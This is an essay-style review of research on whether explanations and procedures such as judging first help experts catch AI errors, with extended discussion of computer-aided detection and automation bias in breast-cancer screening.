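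In the study, 1,626 crowdworkers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. Participants who judged reviews earned an extra bonus if they scored above 90%, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

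On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the predicted answer. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks, compared with showing only the AI's answer and confidence. But on the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the predicted answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. A beer review has only two possible labels, so people must have accepted the AI's advice more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

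On the book reviews, by contrast, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and participants found out after every answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes. A doctor who waits weeks for a biopsy or follow-up scan would take much longer to learn this.

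Better highlights, chosen by a person instead of the AI, didn't make participants more accurate. In a pilot study, highlighting the evidence for both answers seemed to make people less likely to follow wrong advice, presumably because it made them consider the alternative. In a sample of participants' own accounts, 42% of those who had seen explanations mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to validate the AI's reasoning.

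These participants weren't experts, and highlighted words are closer to a saliency map than a list of concepts. Later results also vary. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. From these rates, d′, a measure of how well people told right advice from wrong, is 0.35 with explanations and 0.27 without, but the researchers warn against concluding that explanations improved this ability. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, explanations didn't significantly increase adherence to the AI's suggestions, possibly because the suggestions alone had already persuaded most people who were open to persuasion.

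### Validation instead of explanation

If explanations don't help doctors catch errors, doctors need another reason to trust a system. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that this should be rigorous validation, which current explanation methods can't replace because they can't justify an individual prediction. They say developers should test a system on many different populations and show that it improves patients' health without disproportionately harming marginalized groups. Ghassemi still considers explanations useful in audits, where specialists look for flaws and biases in the model.

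Doctors safely prescribed acetaminophen for decades without fully understanding how it works, because trials had shown that it worked. Afroogh and colleagues, who include Ghassemi, want experts in each field to certify AI systems in a similar way. Their evidence includes a trial in which explanations did not help 457 clinicians recognize that a model was biased.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, extend the argument to chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model generates before its answer. They argue that this text makes the model appear to reason, and that people defer to it because they also believe AI is more capable than they are. Lack and colleagues describe a study in which some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".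 This is a serious problem for the idea that experts can catch errors by checking concepts, because these participants noticed the false claim but took it as a sign of knowledge they lacked. They would actively discourage asking models to give users reasons for their outputs.

Afroogh and colleagues aim their criticism at explanations that developers add to an opaque model afterwards. They exempt models that people can interpret directly, which may include concept bottleneck models. But even a faithful display can make people less alert. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, an experiment cited in Ghassemi's talk, people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see the formula by which the model weighed its inputs. A bottleneck model that adds up weighted concepts uses the same kind of formula.

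### When deferring is rational

Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases and an expert working alone is right in 80%, on a task with two possible answers. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the AI's ten-point lead comes entirely from cases where they disagree. The AI must therefore be right in most disagreements, however much their errors overlap. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 26 of 100 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of those and the expert in 8. An expert who knows only this should follow the AI every time. To overrule it, she needs further evidence that is more than 2.25 times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

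People often defer less than they should by this standard. In the earlier experiments that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, the AI alone did better than people who had its help. In one of them, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Always following it would have raised their accuracy by more than 12 percentage points.

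An explanation can also be evidence of competence. If accurate systems name the relevant signs more often than inaccurate ones, a doctor has good reason to trust a system more when it names them. Lack and colleagues discuss a stronger position, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's pre-emption thesis. It holds that a trusted authority's judgment should replace one's own weighing of the evidence, not just add to it, as when a patient takes a good doctor's advice. Lack and colleagues accept that an AI can have authority for a particular task, provided its users understand what it can and can't do.

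The main objection is that experts review an AI's answers to catch its errors, however accurate it is on average. An expert who follows the AI in all 26 disagreements scores 90%, the same as the AI alone, and replaces 8 of her own correct answers with the AI's wrong ones.

The average can also change. If a new disease lowers the AI's accuracy to 70% while the expert's stays at 80%, always deferring lowers her accuracy by ten points instead of raising it by ten. Ghassemi raised this possibility herself, using a pandemic as the example. In the preprint *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022), Cinà, Röber and colleagues argue that clinical validation alone can't prevent a loss of control over AI, and that explanations are the main tool against it. Ghassemi's answer is to tell doctors when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because of the population it was trained on. Such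 a warning would help a dermatologist decide which diagnoses to examine more closely, but it wouldn't show her that the "black dots" in one of them were air bubbles.

### The prediction

If concept-level explanations mainly make experts defer, experts who see them should accept both right and wrong advice more often than experts who see only the prediction, with little change in how well they distinguish the two (d′). If the explanations help experts check the model, those experts should accept wrong advice less often.

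The clearest test is to show experts a wrong prediction based on a concept they can see is false. Compared with experts who saw no concepts, those who check the concepts should reject the prediction more often, and those who defer should accept it more often.

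## The case that working procedure matters more

Other researchers put more weight on the conditions under which an expert reads a list of concepts than on the list itself. They think whether she catches a wrong diagnosis depends mainly on how much effort checking takes and whether she sees the AI's advice before or after forming her own opinion.

Two clinics might use the same skin-lesion system differently. In one, the dermatologist sees "melanoma" and a list of the signs behind it as soon as she opens the case, and she has half a minute per lesion. In the other, she records her own diagnosis first and then has time to compare it with the system's. If these researchers are right, the second clinic will catch more of the system's errors, and removing the list from both clinics would matter less than this difference in procedure.

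### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat accepting wrong advice as a choice. A person can rely on the AI's answer, which takes almost no effort, or she can do the task herself or check the answer. She weighs the effort against what a right answer is worth to her, often without noticing. An explanation will make her accept wrong advice less often only if it makes checking much easier than redoing the task.

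This could explain why so many experiments found no benefit. Checking a written argument about a reading-comprehension question takes about as long as answering the question. Checking an AI's calorie estimates for each ingredient of a meal is about as hard as estimating the calories of the whole meal.

To test the idea, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 crowdworkers solved mazes. Each maze had four exits, one of them correct, and a simulated AI picked the correct exit 80% of the time. Some people saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, which people could easily solve alone, seeing the route made no difference to how often they accepted wrong answers, and at 25 by 25 it made no clear difference. At 50 by 50, people who saw the route accepted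 fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall.

Other participants got the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right" and so on) beside the maze. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. The two explanations held the same information, so the difference must come from the effort of using it. In a small exploratory test, the highlighting turned blue where the route crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent.

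The maze task favored explanations, though, because every wrong answer came with a mistake anyone could see, such as a path that crossed a wall. If an AI mistakes a harmless mole for melanoma and cites two signs of the disease that the mole really has, the explanation contains no such mistake for a dermatologist to find.

### Explanations that verify an answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, go further and argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They compare the highlighted route to a solution of a hard mathematical puzzle. It can take enormous work to find out whether three colors are enough to color the points of a network so that no two linked points match, but anyone can check a finished coloring by going through the links. Highlighted words in a movie review, by contrast, show what influenced the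 model's verdict, but the reader still has to read the rest of the review to know whether the verdict is right.

If Fok and Weld are correct, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. An explanation that a model made up afterwards is still useful if it lets someone verify the answer. Nobody can work through a printout of a thousand weights, so it is useless for this purpose even though it is faithful. This conflicts with Rudin's view that an explanation should be the computation itself. Fok and Weld still value faithful explanations for finding faults in a model and for audits.

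As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments and record whether people and the AI together did better than either alone. The combination did better in all five tasks where they judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, which include mazes and trivia questions. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence had the same effect without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public. The combination did not do better in the only medical task, the treatment of sepsis, and they think medical explanations usually don't allow verification.

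They also point out that a check can sometimes confirm an answer but not refute it. If a proposed route through a maze crosses a wall, the route is bad, but the maze may still have a way out. Similarly, a diagnosis may be right even if the reason given for it is false. A doctor who spots the false reason may wrongly reject the diagnosis. Even if she avoids that mistake, she has to make the diagnosis from scratch, so she saves no time.

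### One easy concept and one disputed concept

Take again the melanoma diagnosis that depends on black dots and radial lines. The dermatologist needs five seconds to see whether the dots are air bubbles. The lines are faint, experienced colleagues would disagree about them, and she needs 40 seconds to make up her mind. If she weighs effort against benefit, she will check a sign when

q · s · L > k,

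where q is the chance that the diagnosis is wrong, s is the share of wrong diagnoses that the check would expose, L is the harm of accepting a wrong one, and k is the effort of checking. This is a simplification, because it leaves out the risk that a check makes her reject a right diagnosis.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong "melanoma" diagnosis leads to an unnecessary biopsy, which she considers as bad as losing 20 minutes. One in five of the system's melanoma diagnoses is wrong. Checking the dots would expose 30% of these errors, and checking the lines another 10%. Checking the dots is then worth 72 seconds to her and takes 5, while checking the lines is worth 24 seconds and takes 40. She checks the dots, finds that they are real, and accepts the diagnosis without judging the lines. If the system improved so that only one melanoma diagnosis in 100 was wrong, checking the dots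 would be worth only 3.6 seconds, less than the 5 it takes, so she would stop doing that too.

The argument about verification leads to a similar conclusion. If the dots are bubbles, she still doesn't know what the lesion is, and if both signs are real, the diagnosis may still be wrong. So the list should help with errors that come from the easy concept but do little about the rest.

### Judging before the advice arrives

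If people skip checks to save effort, a designer can make the check easier to do or harder to skip. *Cognitive forcing functions* make it harder to skip by interrupting a person, for example with a checklist or a compulsory pause, to push her to think before she decides. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 crowdworkers. The participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI offered suggestions, which were right for 75% of the meals. Depending on the design, people had to decide before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it.

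The explanations resembled a list of concepts, because they named the ingredients the AI had recognized. Whenever the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognize the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, so that ingredient was missing from the list. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed, but few did. Of the people who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, only 8% picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, compared with 49% of those who worked without an AI. Forcing raised the figure to 27% and reduced the share who followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%.

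I think this is the best evidence that procedure matters, because people caught more errors even though the explanation stayed the same. But forcing reversed less than half of the drop in performance that the AI's advice had caused. The three forcing designs also didn't differ significantly, so we can't attribute the improvement to judging first in particular.

Experts may behave differently from crowdworkers. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked each of 40 dog x-rays for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's conclusions with the x-ray. The other recorded provisional findings first, then saw the AI's conclusions and could revise their own.

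Radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, they had a stricter threshold for accepting advice, and nothing suggests that they were better at telling right advice from wrong. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its conclusions at once were slightly more accurate than those who judged first, though accepting wrong advice cancelled most of the gain. The order made little difference for findings that were critical or life-threatening to the animal. That fits the cost account quite well, because people should make the effort to check when a mistake would be serious, whatever the order.

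### Comparing with examples, opinions and sources

Procedures can also give an expert something to compare the AI's answer with. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) paired each AI diagnosis of a chest x-ray with four other x-rays in which physicians had confirmed that diagnosis. If the AI's answer is "collapsed lung", the physician can see whether the patient's x-ray looks like the four examples. The 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, diagnosed 12 x-rays each. The AI was right about two-thirds of the x-rays.

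| Help the physicians received | Right diagnosis when the AI was right | Right diagnosis when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and saliency map | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% |

The examples may have helped physicians accept right advice, but they did not visibly help them reject wrong advice. The differences are small and the margins of error are wide. The 27% in the last row could plausibly be anything from 12% to 43%, because each physician saw only about one wrong diagnosis with each kind of help. The x-rays that the AI got wrong were also hard for people, who diagnosed only 24% of them correctly on their own. Since there were 14 possible answers, a physician who rejected the AI's mistake could still choose another wrong diagnosis. The experiment may therefore have missed some cases where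 physicians noticed the AI's error.

In a more elaborate procedure, the AI compares its reasoning with the clinician's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4 to analyze a case independently, then show where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed and briefly critique each diagnosis. They randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see the AI's analysis before or after writing their own, and two physicians graded the answers without knowing who had produced them.

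Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With ordinary resources such as medical databases, they scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. If judging first protected clinicians, one would expect the opposite, but the AI scored 87% by itself, so most of its advice was good. Everett and colleagues didn't analyze wrong advice separately. When the AI went second, clinicians' scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Both groups could see the comparison of the two analyses, so the trial can't show how much the comparison contributed.

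The trial did uncover a problem with asking for the clinician's opinion first. The clinicians pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and these seem to have influenced the AI even though it had instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI did. An AI that repeats a clinician's mistake can't help her find it. Independent double reading, in which neither reader knows the other's opinion, avoids this problem.

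A system can show the material behind its answer instead of giving a second opinion. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 crowdworkers decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents the verdict was based on. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. In all groups, people rated the documents as the most useful source. Those who had a written explanation used the documents less, and turned to them mainly when the explanation seemed inadequate.

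So an explanation can replace a check that people would otherwise have made. The documents were also unusually easy to open. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, where the sources were links to other websites, participants clicked on them only 22–28% of the time. Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show whether they helped people reject wrong verdicts.

### Separating timing from transparency

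Most of these experiments changed the timing of advice or the information that came with it. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, varied both. Eight professional sleep scorers searched overnight recordings for arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that doctors count to diagnose conditions such as sleep apnea. The scorers saw the AI's suggestions either from the start or only in a second pass, after scoring the recording alone. With each timing, they worked once with suggestions alone and once with explanations as well, which showed the AI's confidence and the signals that most influenced it. These explanations are closer to a saliency map than to a list of concepts.

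The timing of the AI's help affected how accurately scorers counted total arousals, but explanations made no significant difference. Relative to the AI's own counting error, scorers' error was about a quarter as large when they got help on a second pass as when they had it from the start. For individual arousals, Kraft and colleagues found an effect of explanations but not of timing. On the second pass, scorers who saw explanations did 30% better, relative to the AI's own performance, than those who saw only its suggestions.

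Both results are weaker than they sound. The scorers worked on a different recording in each of the four conditions, and the AI was better on some recordings than on others. About half of the 30% comes from the AI doing worse on the recording that came with explanations, which made the scorers look better by comparison. Both results also use the hospital's original annotations as the right answers. Those came from the data set used to train the AI, so scorers who moved closer to them could just have been agreeing with the AI more.

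Comparing the scorers' marks with their own consensus suggests that this is what happened. After the second pass, they had found 84% of the consensus arousals instead of 69%, but the share of their marks that were correct fell from 51% to 44%. The score combining these two measures stayed at 0.57. The scorers added many of the AI's suggestions, especially when they had explanations, and almost never deleted a mark of their own. Kraft and colleagues conclude that on average the scorers couldn't reliably tell correct AI suggestions from incorrect ones. However, the consensus is a weak standard because the scorers agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance.

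Help from the start can lead a scorer to check only what the AI has marked. In the last session, one scorer did this, skipping the rest of the recording and finishing in five minutes. The typical time for that condition was 18 minutes.

### The price of a slower procedure

A second pass takes time. Without explanations, the sleep scorers' sessions lasted a median of 38 minutes with a second pass, compared with 18 minutes with help from the start. Explanations raised these medians to 66 and 36 minutes. In the GPT-4 trial, clinicians who wrote their own analysis first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half excluding six people who didn't follow the instructions. The veterinary radiologists, however, were no slower when they judged first, perhaps partly because they rarely revised their findings afterwards.

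People also tend to dislike the procedures that protect them. Six of the eight sleep scorers preferred having the AI's help from the start, and the radiologists who judged first found the AI less useful. In the experiment with meals, people found the forcing designs more complex, and those who trusted the AI most did worst when it was wrong. The forcing designs also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than those who don't, so in a hospital they might help the least careful readers least. The clinicians in the GPT-4 trial were an exception to this dislike, as about 95% in both groups said they would use the system in their daily work.

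The most serious drawback is that people reject right advice. Buçinca and colleagues found no overall gain from forcing. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Given how often they were right when the AI was wrong, they must have followed its right advice in roughly 67% of cases with forcing and 72% without. The d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, is about 0.5 with forcing and 0.2 without. Forcing may therefore have made people better at judging advice as well as more reluctant to accept it, but these estimates are too rough to be sure.

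If an AI is right 75% of the time, losing 5 points of accuracy when its advice is right and gaining 19 when it is wrong almost cancel out. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by 3.8 points. A hospital could still accept that loss if the errors its doctors caught were dangerous enough, but the doctors' work would be slower and less pleasant, and they would be less accurate on average.

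### Results that would count against this view

Researchers could test the case for procedure by repeating the sleep-scoring design with lists of concepts, more experts and the same mix of cases in every condition. The case would fail if experts who saw the concepts accepted less wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice, whether the list came before or after their own judgment. That improvement would also have to be larger than the effect of changing the order.

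Someone who thinks explanations help by making checking easier could reply that the list had done only that. To answer this, the researchers would need a second display that takes just as long to check, such as a few similar cases with known diagnoses. If experts still caught more errors with the concepts, the benefit would have to come from the information in the concepts. If they caught equally many with both displays, it would make sense to choose concepts that experts can check quickly and to drop the disputed ones from the list.

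## Computer-aided detection and second readers

The longest record of experts working with image software that makes mistakes comes from breast screening. The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in 1998, and by 2012 most American screening centers used it. CAD software marks suspicious places on an image without giving reasons. Researchers can later use cancer registries to find out which women had cancer and count the tumors that radiologists missed with and without the software.

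### How CAD marks a mammogram

Much of the early research used a system called ImageChecker, which searched a digitized mammogram for patterns typical of cancer, such as specks of calcium and dense masses, and marked each one. The radiologist was supposed to study the films as usual, then look at the marks and return to any area she had passed over. She alone decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. The marks were meant to draw her attention to things she had missed, and didn't indicate whether a spot was malignant.

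Nearly all the marks are false, because cancer is rare among the women screened. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) counted 3,159 cancers in 625,625 examinations, or about 5 per 1,000. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) report that ImageChecker correctly marked around 90% of cancers in an early evaluation and placed an average of 2.06 marks per case. At these rates, it would mark four or five cancers in 1,000 examinations and place about 2,060 marks in all. Even if each of those cancers got two correct marks, one in each view of the breast, more than 99% of the marks would be false.

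Radiologists would have found most of the cancers marked by CAD anyway. In the most optimistic case that Lehman and colleagues consider, CAD helps a radiologist find 20% more cancers, or about one more per 1,000 women. To find that extra cancer, she has to act on the mark that points to it and dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks.

American clinics adopted CAD quickly, mostly before anyone knew whether it worked in practice. In 2001, radiologists used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms for women on Medicare. Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost more than $400 million a year.

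### Results in everyday practice

The early evidence came largely from selected sets of mammograms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms that had been passed as clear. Doctors had found cancer in 31 of the women before the next screening round. With CAD, the radiologists recalled 42% of the women with cancer instead of 32%, but also 24% of the healthy women instead of 17%.

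The measure d′ can separate the two effects here too, if we count recalling a woman with cancer as a hit and recalling a healthy woman as a false alarm. It is about 0.5 both with and without CAD. The marks made the radiologists more willing to recall women, but no better at telling which of them had cancer.

Researchers found much the same in ordinary clinics. A 2007 study by the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of American registries that links mammograms to later cancer diagnoses, covered 43 facilities from 1998 to 2002. Seven of them introduced ImageChecker during that time. At those seven, the recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, and the number of biopsies rose by a fifth. Radiologists recalled 80.4% of the women with cancer before the change and 84.0% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of cancers found hardly changed, going from 4.15 to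 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

These rates give a d′ of 2.13 with CAD and 2.15 without, so again the radiologists had mainly become more willing to recall patients. Across all 43 facilities, accuracy was lower with CAD after the researchers adjusted for differences in patients and radiologists. They estimated that the software led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer detected. That cancer might be a ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and tends to grow slowly.

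Only 156 women in the study had cancer after their clinic introduced CAD, so the study could have missed a moderate gain in sensitivity (the share of cancers that radiologists catch). A follow-up of 1.6 million mammograms, which NEJM Clinician summarizes, had far more cases. It found a smaller rise in recalls, from 8.4% to 8.9%, and no change in sensitivity.

These radiologists were new to CAD and worked mostly with film, which may have limited its benefit. Lehman and colleagues therefore studied digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and radiologists correctly cleared about 91.5% of healthy women either way. The results were similar when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with the software.

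The result was more worrying for the 107 radiologists who used CAD only some of the time. They caught 89.6% of cancers without it and 83.3% with it. The same radiologists read mammograms from different women in each condition, however, and clinics may have used CAD more for difficult cases. These radiologists also did most of their reading with CAD, so the figure without it is based on far fewer cancers. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the comparison.

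### Double reading and the English trial

Many European countries use an older safeguard called double reading, in which two readers independently interpret every mammogram. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration by a third reader or through a joint discussion. Programs differ in how they arbitrate and how much the readers know about each other's findings.

Suppose each reader finds 80% of cancers and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they would miss 4%, so the pair would find 20% more cancers than one reader. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* reviews studies in which a second reader found 4% to 14% more cancers. The gain is smaller partly because a cancer that is hard for one reader tends to be hard for the other. When the readers disagree, arbitration can also go against the one who was right.

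In the CADET II trial, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) tested whether computer-aided detection (CAD) could replace the second reader. They randomly assigned 31,057 women in England's routine screening program to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both. Most were assigned to both, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same mammograms. Double reading found 199 of 227 cancers and single reading with CAD found 198. Single readers with CAD recalled slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%.

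CAD did as well as a second radiologist in England but added nothing in the United States, mainly because the studies made different comparisons. The American registries compared one reader using CAD with one reader working alone. The English trial compared one reader using CAD with two readers. It had no group in which a single reader worked alone, so it can't show how many of the 198 cancers the single readers would have found without CAD's marks.

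Still, if a second reader finds about 10% more cancers, software that matches a second reader should produce a similar gain, but the registries showed no gain. The setting may partly explain this. English readers worked under a trial protocol, while American radiologists could glance at the marks or ignore them. American radiologists also recalled about three times as many women to begin with, so they may already have acted on many of the doubtful spots that CAD would have marked.

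A clinic that buys CAD may change in other ways at the same time, and a registry study can only partly adjust for this. A trial avoids that problem, but its readers may use CAD more carefully than most readers do. The registries are the better guide for deciding whether to pay for CAD in American clinics.

Neither kind of study shows how often readers caught the software's mistakes. In the English trial, the single readers could have detected some cancers only because the software marked them and missed others only because it didn't, and the total would still have been 198.

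### False marks and missing marks

CAD can lead a radiologist to follow a false mark and recall a healthy woman, or to pass over a cancer because the software didn't mark it. Both errors are forms of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or the lack of one, against the available evidence. The second error is more dangerous for the patient, and the numbers involved in CAD make it more tempting.

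Suppose five of 1,000 women have cancer, and software correctly marks 90% of cancers. Suppose it also leaves 30% of healthy women's mammograms unmarked, which is typical of the test sets that Alberdi and colleagues describe. The chance of cancer is 1 in 200 before the radiologist looks at the marks. It rises only to about 1 in 156 if the mammogram has any marks, but falls to about 1 in 600 if it has none. A radiologist who uses such software for a while could reasonably learn to ignore the marks and to relax when she sees none.

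Alberdi and colleagues found signs of this in data from a British trial in which 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without ImageChecker. The software made no significant difference to average accuracy. But readers who were unsure about a healthy woman when working without the software tended to move toward the right decision when they used it. The researchers suspected that the absence of marks reassured them.

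To see what happens when such reassurance is false, the researchers put together 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer. The software had missed 20 of the cancers, marking only the wrong areas in 11 and nothing in 9. Twenty film readers from British screening centers judged the cases with the software's output. They did so poorly that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without it.

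| Case | Right decisions with CAD | Right decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong areas | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, false marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Seven of the nine cancers that CAD did not mark were each recalled by at most two of the 20 readers using it. Some of these tumors may have been impossible to see. Six senior readers re-examined all the cancers, knowing where each one was, and the researchers used their judgments to class six of them as probably undetectable. When those six were excluded, readers found 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it.

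The missing marks may not explain the whole gap. The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every row of the table, even where the software had marked the cancer correctly, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Readers without CAD found 46% of the unmarked cancers. If the results on the correctly marked cancers show how reluctant the readers with CAD were, reluctance alone would have lowered that to about 31%. They actually found 21%, so by this rough estimate the missing marks account for less than half of the gap. But working with the software may have made them reluctant.

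The readers also had little reason to expect so many failures. All of them had used ImageChecker in the earlier trial, where it missed far fewer cancers. In the new set, a third of the unmarked mammograms showed cancer, compared with perhaps 1 in 600 in real screening. Half of the readers later filled in a questionnaire. Five of those ten found the marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting, even though the software had missed two-thirds of the cancers in the new set.

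Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations for the missed tumors. A reader who sees no marks may stop searching too soon. Or she may notice something suspicious but decide it is harmless because the software didn't mark it. In the second case, she is using the software to judge what she sees, although its designers built it only to help her find suspicious areas.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten British screening readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers read 60 cases unaided and the same cases with AI six weeks later. Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, they caught a median of 71% unaided and 39% with AI. With AI, their eyes also settled on slightly fewer points per second in these cases, which fits a less thorough search.

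The AI wrongly flagged 14 healthy women, and readers cleared 39% of them with its help, up from 21% without it. This is the opposite of what deference would predict. In one of these cases, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers recalled the woman when they worked unaided, but only two did when they saw the AI's three marks, which had suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Such low scores may have reassured the readers about something they had already found worrying.

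Alternatively, readers may have been less willing to recall women the second time. That would lower the number of cancers they caught and raise the number of healthy women they cleared, as happened here. Everyone read without AI first, so the experiment can't rule this out. The readers also had little experience with AI, as Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.

Other experts do follow false marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). When the AI marked a normal vessel, the share of cases that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. *The message matters* reviews earlier research in which people raised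 more false alarms when a mark was wrong, and missed more cancers when the software failed to mark one than they did with no software.

Taib and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. This seems sensible, but it has two drawbacks. Software that misses fewer cancers will usually make more marks, and readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on cases with none. Unmarked breasts would also be cancer-free more often, so a radiologist would have even less reason to search them carefully and might be less likely to find any cancer the software still missed.

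### Wrong categories

Newer software often suggests a conclusion as well as a location. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when that conclusion is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to give each of 50 mammograms a category from BI-RADS, a standard system whose categories range from a normal result to a finding highly suggestive of cancer. Each mammogram came with a category presented as an AI system's suggestion but chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

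| Radiologists | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. If these rates hold for the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced group got about 62% right and the very experienced group about 71%. Someone copying every suggestion would have scored 70%. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, a mistake that could lead to unnecessary tests in a clinic.

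However, the experiment had no condition in which radiologists worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the 12 mammograms were harder to categorize than the rest. If they were, the drop from about 80% to 20% overstates the effect of bad advice, because a radiologist who ignored the suggestion could still have chosen the wrong category. The radiologists may also have learned to trust the system from the ten correct suggestions at the start, though they would learn the same from a good system in a real clinic.

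A picture in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) shows that the system's screen could also display a heat map, but a heat map does not explain why the system chose one category over another. Dratsch suggests that hospitals could reduce the problem through three measures that the experiment did not test: showing how confident the system is, teaching radiologists how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions.

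### Software as first or second reader

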